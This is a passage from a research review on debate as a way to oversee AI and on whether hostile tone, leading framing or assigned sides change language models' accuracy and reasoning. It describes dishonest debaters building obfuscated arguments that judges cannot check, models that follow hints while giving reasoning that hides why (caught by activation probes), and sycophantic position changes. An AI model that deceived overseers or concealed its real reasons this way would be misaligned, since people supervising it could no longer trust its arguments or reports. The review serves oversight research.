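### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew which half of each range Alice had miscounted. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that when people debated, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

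Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, which are far harder to find. Alice, the dishonest debater, says it is prime. She can choose a suitable number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't reliably tell which unless he can factor the number. After 20 such splits, the debate ends at one of about a million small ranges. If Bob guesses, he will almost certainly pick one where Alice is right.

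Bob can still say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who insists it has a flaw but can't point to one.

Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater might be able to explain the trick in the factoring example, but they saw no similar solution in their debates about physics problems. A dishonest debater in those debates could keep adding relevant-sounding subclaims that were about 50% likely to be true even if the main answer was false. Honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two of them already contained around 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the debaters' largest disagreement on any single claim was about 100% versus 96%.

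This is a direct problem for the central claim, because Bob can know that Alice is lying and still be unable to refute her. The PSPACE theorem still holds, but only because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor the number.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In the simplest version of its protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Alice can't hide a mistake in an unwritten step, so Bob can find it by reading through her reasoning. The honest debater needs to do only somewhat more work than solving the problem would take, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the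 reasoning is.

People don't always agree, so a second version lets the debaters argue about probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge polls a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem limits how sensitive the conclusion can be to them. If changing the probabilities of individual judgments by δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the judge needs on the order of K² human judgments. This saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 for an argument with 10,000 steps.

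The protocol also assumes that the models can predict human judgments accurately and that Alice can write the entire argument in steps a person could check. The second assumption may be the harder one to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI may be far too long to write out in a form people can check. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of hidden flaws.

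The opponent also may not be essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced competition because the main theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when the answer depends on human judgments that nobody can write as a program. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with one prover for computations that depend on such judgments.

### Letting the opponent bet against an argument

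In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) kept the short debates but gave Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it further. A human judges the last claim. If Bob gave that claim probability *p*, Alice earns *v* − *p* for calling *p* too low, or *p* − *v* for calling it too high, where *v* is 1 if the human accepts the claim and 0 if not.

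Suppose Alice argues that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible values of its smallest prime factor into ten ranges and claiming that each is empty. Bob knows from a fast test that the number isn't prime. He answers that exactly one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. This makes Alice's conclusion false, and to profit she has to show that one of the 90% figures is wrong. But if she doesn't know where the factor is either, any claim she picks has a 90% chance of being true. If the human judged it immediately, calling Bob's figure too low would earn her an average of

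0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob has defeated the argument without finding its flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do something similar against any dishonest strategy, on average over many questions, with computing effort comparable to Alice's. The effort rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so Alice must keep that number small.

The difficulty shifts to an honest Alice, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. She can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 when two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and Alice argues from the majority.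 An argument that needs all of its 20 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 20.

Even a fairly stable argument may give developers only a weak training signal. Over *d* rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that is about 0.0002, while the last round alone can be worth up to a full point. The protocol also rejects true answers supported only by unstable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. They later corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

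### When the judge is wrong

Both protocols use human judgment as their standard of truth. Majority voting can reduce random mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But it doesn't correct a misconception that all the judges share, and a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to look for such misconceptions.

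In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. Its mistakes were spread across many digits with random pixels but concentrated on 8s and 9s after debates, because the dishonest debater could exploit the judge's weaknesses and easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

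For human judges, Irving and colleagues worry most about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems true. They suggest choosing better judges, training them, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. They also expect debate to work well above some threshold of judging ability, but they don't know whether people reach it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether their own method could work with a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions.

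Narrowing the dispute offers some protection against a judge's mistaken beliefs. A judge who is wrong about how common primes are can still multiply 13 by 17. Narrowing helps less when the last step is a matter of opinion, such as whether a study of caffeine has a clear flaw.

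## The case that a hostile or contested framing hardly matters in itself

On the third view, a hostile or contested framing changes a model's accuracy only when it introduces misleading content, such as a false premise, or triggers a habit from training, such as agreeing with the user. The reasoning is that a language model, unlike a trial lawyer, may gain nothing by winning unless its developers have trained it to win. If this view is right, a model should be as likely to factor 221 correctly as 13 × 17 when the user is insulting as when the user is polite.

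This view is an interpretation of separate results, and no school of researchers holds it as a doctrine. Most of the results come from people who were studying politeness or opinion surveys, some of whom think that tone does matter.

### The motives that bias people

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to the cues that bias people. They repeated four experiments on political motivated reasoning with ten models from five families. They call these "base" models, meaning that nobody told the models to play a particular kind of person, such as a Democrat or a retired teacher. The term usually refers to models that have been through only the first stage of training.

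In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 American energy law and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Some knew they would later have to justify their party affiliation, and they moved towards their party's position. Others knew they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to encourage accuracy. The other three experiments used topics such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts.

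Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and asked each model for 3,574 responses. They checked whether the versions of a text that raised support among people also raised it among models. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and only 3 of 22 values were significantly above zero. Another 18 comparisons were impossible because the models failed to give enough usable answers. The framing sometimes affected whether a model gave a usable answer. On the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku often failed to answer when the text appealed to party loyalty, but not otherwise.

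The models did not copy the human pattern, but this supports the third view less than it seems to, because a reminder of party loyalty is unlikely to affect a model that has no party. Pate and colleagues still found no human pattern when they added demographic profiles in one experiment, though they cite earlier studies in which models with personas did show motivated reasoning. A low correlation also shows only that the models reacted differently from people, and the framing may still have affected their answers. Finally, the experiments measured opinions rather than accuracy, since there is no correct level of support for an energy law.

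A model can also get a goal from its instructions. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), models instructed to pursue profit identified the same risks as models without that instruction, but they judged the severity differently and found reasons to dismiss the risks. A model with no stake of its own may therefore still be biased when its instructions favour a particular conclusion.

### Rude questions and polite ones

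Experiments on tone test accuracy more directly, because they use questions with known answers and don't assign a side. In October 2025, Dobariya and Kumar reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when they insulted it. They wrote each of 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and asked every version ten times. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% in the very polite tone to 84.8% in the very rude one.

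Two months later, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* found the opposite pattern, but the differences were small. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects, in three tones. The largest difference in any subject was 3.2 percentage points, between Llama's accuracy on neutral and very rude philosophy questions.

Dobariya and Kumar gave GPT-4o their original 50 questions again in their May 2026 follow-up. Accuracy no longer rose steadily with rudeness: it was 82.2% in the very polite tone, 80.4% in the neutral tone and 82.6% in the very rude tone. On their larger set of 570 questions, GPT-4o did best in the neutral tone, but only threats lowered its accuracy significantly.

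Other models in the follow-up were much more sensitive. ChatGPT-5-nano lost 11 points when threatened, as described earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 73.0% when the prompt was polite, 64.2% when it was threatening and 60.5% when it was full of flattery. Hostility can't explain the drop under flattery.

In July, the same two researchers tested the same four models on 570 questions drawn in the same way (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*). They used new opening lines, similar in length across tones, and told the models to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the neutral and threatening tones.

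| Model | May, neutral | May, threatened | July, neutral | July, threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 87.0 |

For three of the four models, the effect of a threat changed direction. The 11-point loss disappeared.

### Why the results point in different directions

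Part of the answer is that 50 questions are too few to rule out chance. Suppose a change of tone makes no difference on average but changes whether one answer in ten is right, with gains and losses equally likely. On 50 questions, five answers change, and the numbers of gains and losses typically differ by about two, which is a gap of 4 points, the same size as the original finding. On 570 questions, the typical gap is about 1 point.

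Asking each question ten times doesn't solve this, because the questions are still the same 50. The significance tests in the October study compared runs, so they are evidence that GPT-4o answered those questions differently in different tones, but not that it would do the same on another 50.

Wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy on individual questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 doctoral-level science questions 100 times each, with prompts that began either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". The share of right answers differed between the two wordings by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Across the whole set, the differences largely cancelled out. A researcher who tested only a few questions could easily conclude that politeness helps or that it hurts, depending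 on the questions chosen.

Making many comparisons adds to the problem. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* made 54 comparisons within subjects without correcting for the number, so two or three false positives would be unsurprising. It found four significant differences. In three of them, very rude prompts did worse than neutral ones, which weakly suggests a real effect. The October study found significant differences in eight of ten pairs of tones. That is too many to attribute to the number of comparisons, so the small set of questions is a more likely explanation.

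Neither problem explains a loss of 11 points on 570 questions, which is more than 60 answers. The wording and the response format are more likely causes. In May, the threats ran to several sentences and the neutral questions had no opening line. The July study changed the opening lines and asked for explicit reasoning at the same time, so it can't show which change removed the effect. But if a threat in itself made ChatGPT-5-nano reason badly, some of the loss should have remained.

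The July prompts were also flawed, because the rude opening line included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", which is an instruction to be brief as well as an insult. With this line, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 25 questions that it answered correctly with the neutral line. In about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut. On one physics problem, it wrote 435 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the rude line and 10,358 after the neutral one. A polite request to hurry might have done the same harm. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because on average the model wrote longer replies to rude prompts than to neutral ones.

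Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between modes of reasoning. On their account, a threat leads Gemini 2.5 Flash to put more effort into reasoning but diverts ChatGPT-5-nano into safety checks. They call this speculative, and it could explain a rise in accuracy as easily as a fall. The third view has the same weakness if "a habit from training" can cover whatever effect researchers find. It is useful only if it predicts which cues will matter.

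Studies that control the wording more tightly mostly find small effects. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) rewrote 353 spoken tasks to sound impatient without adding insults, threats, deadlines or new facts. The tasks included maths problems, writing instructions and multiple-choice questions. Across eight models that take speech directly, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.6, and the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.6. The models could detect the frustration, because when asked to judge the speaker's tone, they were far more likely to label it frustrated if they had heard the frustrated wording.

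Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put sentences expressing anger, disgust and four other emotions before questions from six standard tests. Accuracy changed little in most cases, but it varied more on questions about social situations, where a person's feelings could plausibly bear on the answer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* that threats and offers of money made no meaningful difference to accuracy on hard academic tests. This would be expected if a model has nothing to lose, but also if it doesn't treat the threats as credible.

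### A polite question can mislead

A question can lean towards an answer without any hostility. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 54,756 differently worded questions about 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one case, someone wants to bring a small claims action against a national chain and asks whom to name. The model must classify the legal problem, and the right answer is "courts". One version asks whether it is a courts question, and another gives the same facts but asks whether it is a consumer question.

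Nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered the legal, financial and medical questions. On neutral multiple-choice questions, they were right 55% to 62% of the time. Framing that favoured the right option raised accuracy to between 70% and 90%. Framing that favoured a wrong option lowered accuracy for seven of the models, while the other two scored slightly higher than they had with neutral framing.

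The effect was much larger in small models. When the question itself suggested an option, Llama 3.1 8B was right 84.4% of the time if the suggestion was correct and 34.3% if it was wrong. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 67.3% and 61.0%. The larger model was hurt much less by bad suggestions, but it also gained much less from good ones. The small model's high score on helpful questions therefore came mostly from agreeing with the suggestion, and is weak evidence that it understood the case.

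Kim and colleagues also separated the suggested answer from the reasons given for it. In a simulated household, a robot controlled by GPT-4.1 mini completed 58% of its task when the phrasing of the instruction suggested the right answer and 53% when it suggested the wrong one. When only an attached reason favored an answer, the figures were 53% and 52%, respectively. In the text-based tests, too, the phrasing of the question caused most of the harm.

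Their strictest score is less alarming than it looks. It counts a case as correct only if the model answers every version correctly, and all nine models scored zero on yes-or-no questions. But each case had at least 54 yes-or-no versions, and a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only 6% of cases. The average scores on these questions are more concerning, because they ranged from 52% to 61% and guessing would score about 50%.

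These results support the claim that hostility hardly matters in itself. A courteous question that suggests the wrong answer can reduce accuracy far more than most of the insults in the tone experiments did. This fits Huang and Zhang's earlier finding that a user's stated opinion shifted models' verdicts more than an insult did.

They also undermine the broader claim that a contested framing hardly matters. Someone who disputes an answer often names another one, and anyone who assigns a model a side has to name a conclusion. "You're wrong, 221 is prime" contains both a challenge and a false suggestion. The suggestion may be what causes the error, but if real disputes nearly always contain one, the view is more useful for explaining errors than as reassurance about accuracy. If the view is right, adding an insult to "Isn't 221 prime?" will make little further difference, and removing the suggestion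 will help a great deal.

### Short answers and no opponent

Kim and colleagues argue that their effect differs from sycophancy because the model reasons from the false assumption in the question rather than giving way to social pressure. Their test can't establish this, because it limited the text models to 8 or 16 tokens per answer, which left no room for written reasoning. Given the July results on tone, the effect might shrink if the models could work through the problem first. It might also survive, if the models used the written reasoning to justify the suggested answer.

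Most of these experiments used older or smaller models, and most used multiple-choice questions, where a model can do little more than pick a letter. Open-ended replies may be more sensitive to tone. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) rated replies on qualities such as clarity and depth. They found that polite prompts improved the average rating by up to 11%, though the best tone differed between English, Hindi and Spanish. However, clearer or deeper replies aren't necessarily more accurate.

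The larger gap is that the tone experiments had no opponent who argued back. The hostility was a sentence or two before the question, and it contained no argument about the answer. An opponent in a debate makes new arguments every turn and, when assigned the wrong side, has to make a false answer look right. Even if models ignore insults completely, a debate would still expose them to the misleading content that, on this view, causes the harm.

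## What an assigned conclusion does to a model's reasoning

The experiments on tone didn't assign the model a conclusion to argue for. If a model is told to argue that 221 is prime, we can't tell from its argument whether its reasoning has changed or only what it says. If a user then asks plainly whether 221 is prime, the model might still answer that it is 13 × 17, or having argued otherwise might make it more likely to say that 221 is prime.

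Two of the three views can explain such a tilt. If it comes from having a side, a model should be more biased after writing a speech than after reading the same speech by someone else. If it comes from misleading text, reading the speech should bias the model about as much as writing it.

### Summaries written for one side

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, studied what models leave out when they write for one party. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. The models summarised each decision four times. For criminal cases, they wrote as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence attorney and with no role. For private cases, they wrote as a judge, as the attorney for each of the two parties and with no role.

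The prompts differed in more than the role. With no role, the model only had to summarise the judgment. The judge's prompt required impartiality, and the prosecutor's included the duty to consider evidence both for and against the accused. Under the defence attorney's prompt, the model had to give the legal arguments that would help a client in a similar position, then the facts supporting them, then answers to likely counterarguments. A model can't follow that prompt without being selective, so some of the selection comes from following instructions.

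Other models did most of the scoring. They listed the legally relevant facts in each court opinion, labelled every fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one party (the defendant in criminal cases, the plaintiff in private ones), and checked which facts each summary contained. The inclusion rate is the share of all the listed facts that a summary contains. The favourability score is

share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included.

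A summary that included 60% of the favourable facts and 50% of the unfavourable ones would score +10 points. Cho and colleagues scored the court's legal reasoning the same way.

Summaries written in an attorney role generally included fewer of the facts than neutral ones. o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its summaries with no role, so the facts weren't left out for lack of space. The extra words presumably went into the arguments and rebuttals that the model was prompted to include.

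The favourability scores are harder to interpret. The table gives them in percentage points for the criminal cases, with positive scores in the defence's favour. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did the scoring separately.

| Summary written as | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence attorney | +1.2 | +4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 | +1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
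| Judge | +2.6 | +3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| No role | +4.7 | +4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |

Both scorers gave higher scores for facts to the summaries with no role than to the defence attorney's, which should have scored highest if the role had made the models pick facts that helped the client. The differences were also small compared with the variation between scoring runs. For legal reasoning, the defence attorney and the prosecutor were about 7 points apart in the expected direction, but most of that gap came from the prosecutor. The defence summaries were only about 2 points more favourable to the defendant than the summaries with no role. In the private cases, the two scorers disagreed about whether the plaintiff's attorney had selected facts in the plaintiff's favour.

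Human readers saw a much stronger bias. Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten decisions, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. The most likely explanation is that they responded to how the summaries were argued, while the favourability score only counts what they contain.

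Cho and colleagues also report that o3-mini, another OpenAI model, rated the attorneys' summaries about half a point more biased than the judges' on a scale from 0 to 10. But the judges' summaries already scored about 6.5, which suggests that the scale mostly measured omissions that any short summary makes. The scoring prompt also described each summary as "tailored to support" someone in the relevant role, which may have influenced the ratings.

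The roles changed how the models presented a case and, to some extent, what they included. The study can't show whether the roles also changed the models' own assessments, because nobody asked the models which side had the better argument. A better test would give a model the attorney's role but ask for a complete and fair summary, as Engel and Glöckner did with people.

### Both debaters expect to win

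A debater's confidence is easier to interpret than its speech, because a model told to argue for a side has not been told to expect to win. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* reports 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and both sides wrote at the same time. After each speech, the model privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained its reasons.

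Only one side can win, so accurate bets would average 50 across all the debates, whoever the judge is. The models' bets averaged 72.9 after the opening speech, 77.7 after the rebuttal and 83.3 after the final speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with bets of at least 75.

The researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself, because two different models could each have had some reason to judge themselves the better debater.

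| Opponent and instructions | Average bet after opening speech | Average bet after final speech |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, with both sides' bets visible | 63.5 | 74.2 |
| A copy, with the odds stated as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

Confidence rose in every version, even though the models read their opponent's case between speeches. This fits the prediction that a model arguing to win will be too confident in its own side. It also resembles what Schwardmann and colleagues found in human debaters, whose confidence didn't fall after an hour of opposition. The remedy that worked for negotiators seems to help models too. When the prompt asked them to consider why their opponent could win, their average bet rose only from 67.0 to 70.1.

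The opening bets could also come from a habit of giving a number in the seventies whenever someone asks how likely an event is. *When Two LLMs Debate* notes that the average bet is close to the 70% or so that people tend to mean by "probably" or "likely". A model with this habit would look overconfident here even if it didn't favour its own side. Asking half the debaters for the *opponent's* chance of winning would separate the two explanations, because a debater that favoured its own side would give a low number, while one with the habit would still say about 70%. The habit doesn't readily explain why the bets kept rising, or why a model that learned the odds were even began at 50% and then drifted upwards.

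Even if a model is biased about its chances of winning, its view of the question may be unaffected, just as a lawyer can expect to win a case she thinks her client ought to lose. The motions had no correct answers, and the researchers found that the AI judges used to pick winners were unreliable. They asked for bets only after the first speech, so there is no record of what each model thought before it argued. The ten models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are several generations behind current ones.

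### Opinions after a one-sided essay

Psychologists have long asked people to write essays against their own views and then measured whether those views changed. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tried this on GPT-4o. In each of 150 conversations, the model wrote an essay supporting Vladimir Putin, an essay opposing him, or an essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told the model to set the essay aside and give its "true perceptions". It answered four questions, on seven-point scales, about Putin's leadership and his effect on Russia.

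The essays had a large effect. Measured in standard deviations of all the ratings, the average rating was 1.04 after an essay supporting Putin, about zero after the unrelated essay, and −1.03 after an essay opposing him.

A second experiment, with 900 conversations, varied how the researchers asked for the essay. In half of the conversations, they ordered the model to write a positive or a negative essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them, a standard way to get people to "choose" the essay an experimenter wants. Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations when the model was ordered to write them and by 2.32 when it was nominally free to choose. A debate protocol that assigns sides is more like the order, which produced most of the effect without offering a choice.

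Lehr and colleagues give particular weight to the extra effect of choice. On the usual theory, people who freely write such an essay have to reconcile it with their view of themselves, while people who were told to write it can attribute it to the instruction. The researchers therefore suggest that GPT-4o has something that functions like a sense of self, though they don't claim that it is conscious. To check whether choice had simply produced better essays, they had Claude 3.5 rate the essays' quality. The effect remained after they controlled for the ratings.

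Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether the model's ratings would shift only if it wrote the essay itself. They repeated the first experiment in three formats, and in each compared essays the model had written with essays the user supplied. The ratings shifted towards the essay's position either way. Text that a model has only read can evidently shift its stated opinion, as one would expect if the misleading content matters more than the role.

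Cummins and colleagues did not retest the effect of choice, so their result doesn't explain that effect. *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) says the original team had claimed only that the model mimics the human pattern. It also says that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

People may not show this effect of choice. When several laboratories repeated the classic experiment with students, writing the essay shifted attitudes, but students who had a choice shifted no more than students who had none, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. GPT-4o may therefore be showing a pattern that psychology textbooks describe but actual people don't show. It might have learned the pattern from descriptions of the older experiments, though this is a guess. It might also be reacting to some other difference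 between the two prompts, since Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can greatly alter a model's output.

Like Spamann's reminder to the law students, the instruction to ignore the essay did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but all the conversations with GPT-4o included the instruction, so there is no comparison without it. Someone who wants a model's view of a subject after having it argue one side would do better to start a new conversation.

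The model's opinions shifted, but there is no correct rating of Putin on a seven-point scale, so the experiments can't show whether it became less accurate. They also can't show whether the model, like the human debaters, would have misjudged relevant facts, such as Russian economic growth.

### Changing sides as the conversation grows

Unlike a one-sided essay, a debate also contains the opponent's arguments. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of both kinds of exposure on a model's stated position by asking the same question before and after a task. In the debates, two models from different developers each took a side on a moral dilemma or a possibly harmful request and tried to convince the other. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds. In the other tasks, the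 model read political books and documents of up to 80,000 words or did its own research online.

The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column covers attempts that relied on relevant information, one of the study's five techniques.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
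| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

The columns on the left and right are not directly comparable, because the reading and research tasks used political survey questions instead of moral dilemmas and safety requests. The percentages also compare each answer with the model's first answer, not with what it would have said if asked again. But GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after doing research, so instability alone is unlikely to explain its 54.7% shift on moral dilemmas unless its answers to those are far less stable.

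These results fit poorly with the motivated-reasoning view, which predicts that a model with a side to defend will hold its position. The researchers chose safety requests on which the two models initially disagreed. If each model then argued for its own first answer, as the design suggests, GPT-5 was giving up positions it had defended for up to ten rounds. That looks more like sycophancy or persuasion than stubbornness.

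This result is consistent with the debaters growing surer of winning. The debaters were trying to beat an opponent before a judge, and the researchers asked them who would win. The models here were trying to convince each other, and the researchers asked them what they thought. A model could easily be overconfident about its chances of winning and still change its answer to the question.

The models' actions also shifted. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which the choice of action implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. After a debate, GPT-5 changed the position implied by its actions in 40.6% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 40.0%, more often than it changed its stated position. So changes in stated position sometimes carried over into action, although the models' stated positions and actions often did not match.

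To test whether relevant information in the reading task had caused the shift in the models' views, the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each survey question from two models, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Hiding up to 200 sentences did not consistently reduce the shift. The general slant of the reading seems to have changed the models' views on topics such as gun control, though slant alone is a poor reason to change a view. However, the test relied on an automatic measure of which sentences were related, and this may have missed passages that mattered.

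### Reasoning towards an answer that is already there

All these experiments examine a model's output after it has argued or read. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, instead looked inside models for signs that they had settled on a conclusion before they began to reason. They tested three small open models, of four to eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge.

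The researchers first asked the model each question without a hint. They then asked it again several times, each time with a hint that favoured a different option, and told it to reason before answering. For one kind of hint, they told the model that an expert had indicated the answer. For another, they hid the answer in a tag that looked like part of the question's formatting. For the third, they made it appear that the model had already answered, say, "A", and then asked it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer.

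A response counts as *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *resistant* if the model kept its original answer, and *aligned* if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. The researchers studied responses whose chain of thought did not mention the hint. In the motivated ones, the model gives what looks like an ordinary argument for the hinted option, even though the hint changed its answer.

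The apparent earlier answer caused the most switching. It is also the hint most like an assigned side, because the model has to justify a conclusion it didn't reach. The models followed hints least often on algebra, where they could work out the answer, and much more often on common-sense questions. This fits the expectation that an assigned conclusion does less harm where the evidence is decisive.

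The researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs, to predict whether a model's response would be motivated. The probes used the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, from after it had received the question and the hint but before it had written any reasoning. Given one case that led to a motivated response and one that didn't, a probe correctly identified which was which 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint, compared with 50% for guessing.

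The researchers also used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge from the finished reasoning whether the hint had caused the answer. On the narrower task of telling motivated responses from aligned ones, a probe applied to the activations before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano did with the full text, and a probe applied after the reasoning did better.

The probes could be detecting uncertainty instead of a decision. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint when a question is hard for it, so a probe that detects uncertainty could make fairly good predictions. The probes therefore don't establish that the model settles on its answer at the start and that the reasoning has no effect on it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause the switch.

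In the same study, when Qwen3-8B received expert hints on general-knowledge questions, a probe on one of its middle layers could identify the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. The probe's accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing partway through, then rose to 95% by the end. The model may have worked on the question for a while and returned to the hint just before answering. But across the study, probes could often recover the hint even when the model had rejected it, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that the model relied on it.

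The label "motivated" also doesn't fit some of these switches well. Taking an expert's word on a question one can't answer is usually sensible, and the label even covers switches from a wrong answer to the right one. The study reports how often the models switched, not how accurate they were, but accuracy probably fell, given the design. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right without hints and follows 40% of the hints that disagree with it. Each question is asked four times, with a hint for a different option each time, which makes 400 prompts.

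- The model's first answer is right in 280 of them. In 210 of these, the hint favours a wrong option, so the model loses 84 right answers.
- Its first answer is wrong in the other 120. In only 30 of these does the hint favour the right option, so the model gains 12 right answers.

Accuracy falls from 70% to 52% because the model follows uninformative hints. It would fall just as far for someone who trusted the expert and openly said so, but the hidden reasoning makes the loss harder for anyone else to notice.

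Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement learning can also increase such rationalising when it rewards behaviour that conflicts with the instructions a model later receives.

### The answer nobody asked for

The most direct test of accuracy would have a model argue an assigned side of a question with a known answer, then ask it privately for the correct answer. None of these studies does that, and such an experiment seems to be missing from the literature. Carro and colleagues, who studied whether models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, asked for the models' positions only before the debates, and their questions were matters of opinion.

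The existing evidence is stronger on effects other than accuracy. Models told to argue for a client select and present material differently, though much of this is what they were told to do. Models in debates are too confident of winning. A model's stated opinion can shift a long way after it writes a one-sided text, but it also shifts when someone else has written the text, so the shift doesn't seem to depend on having a side. This supports the view that misleading content matters more than the adversarial setting, though a model assigned the wrong side has to produce that content itself.

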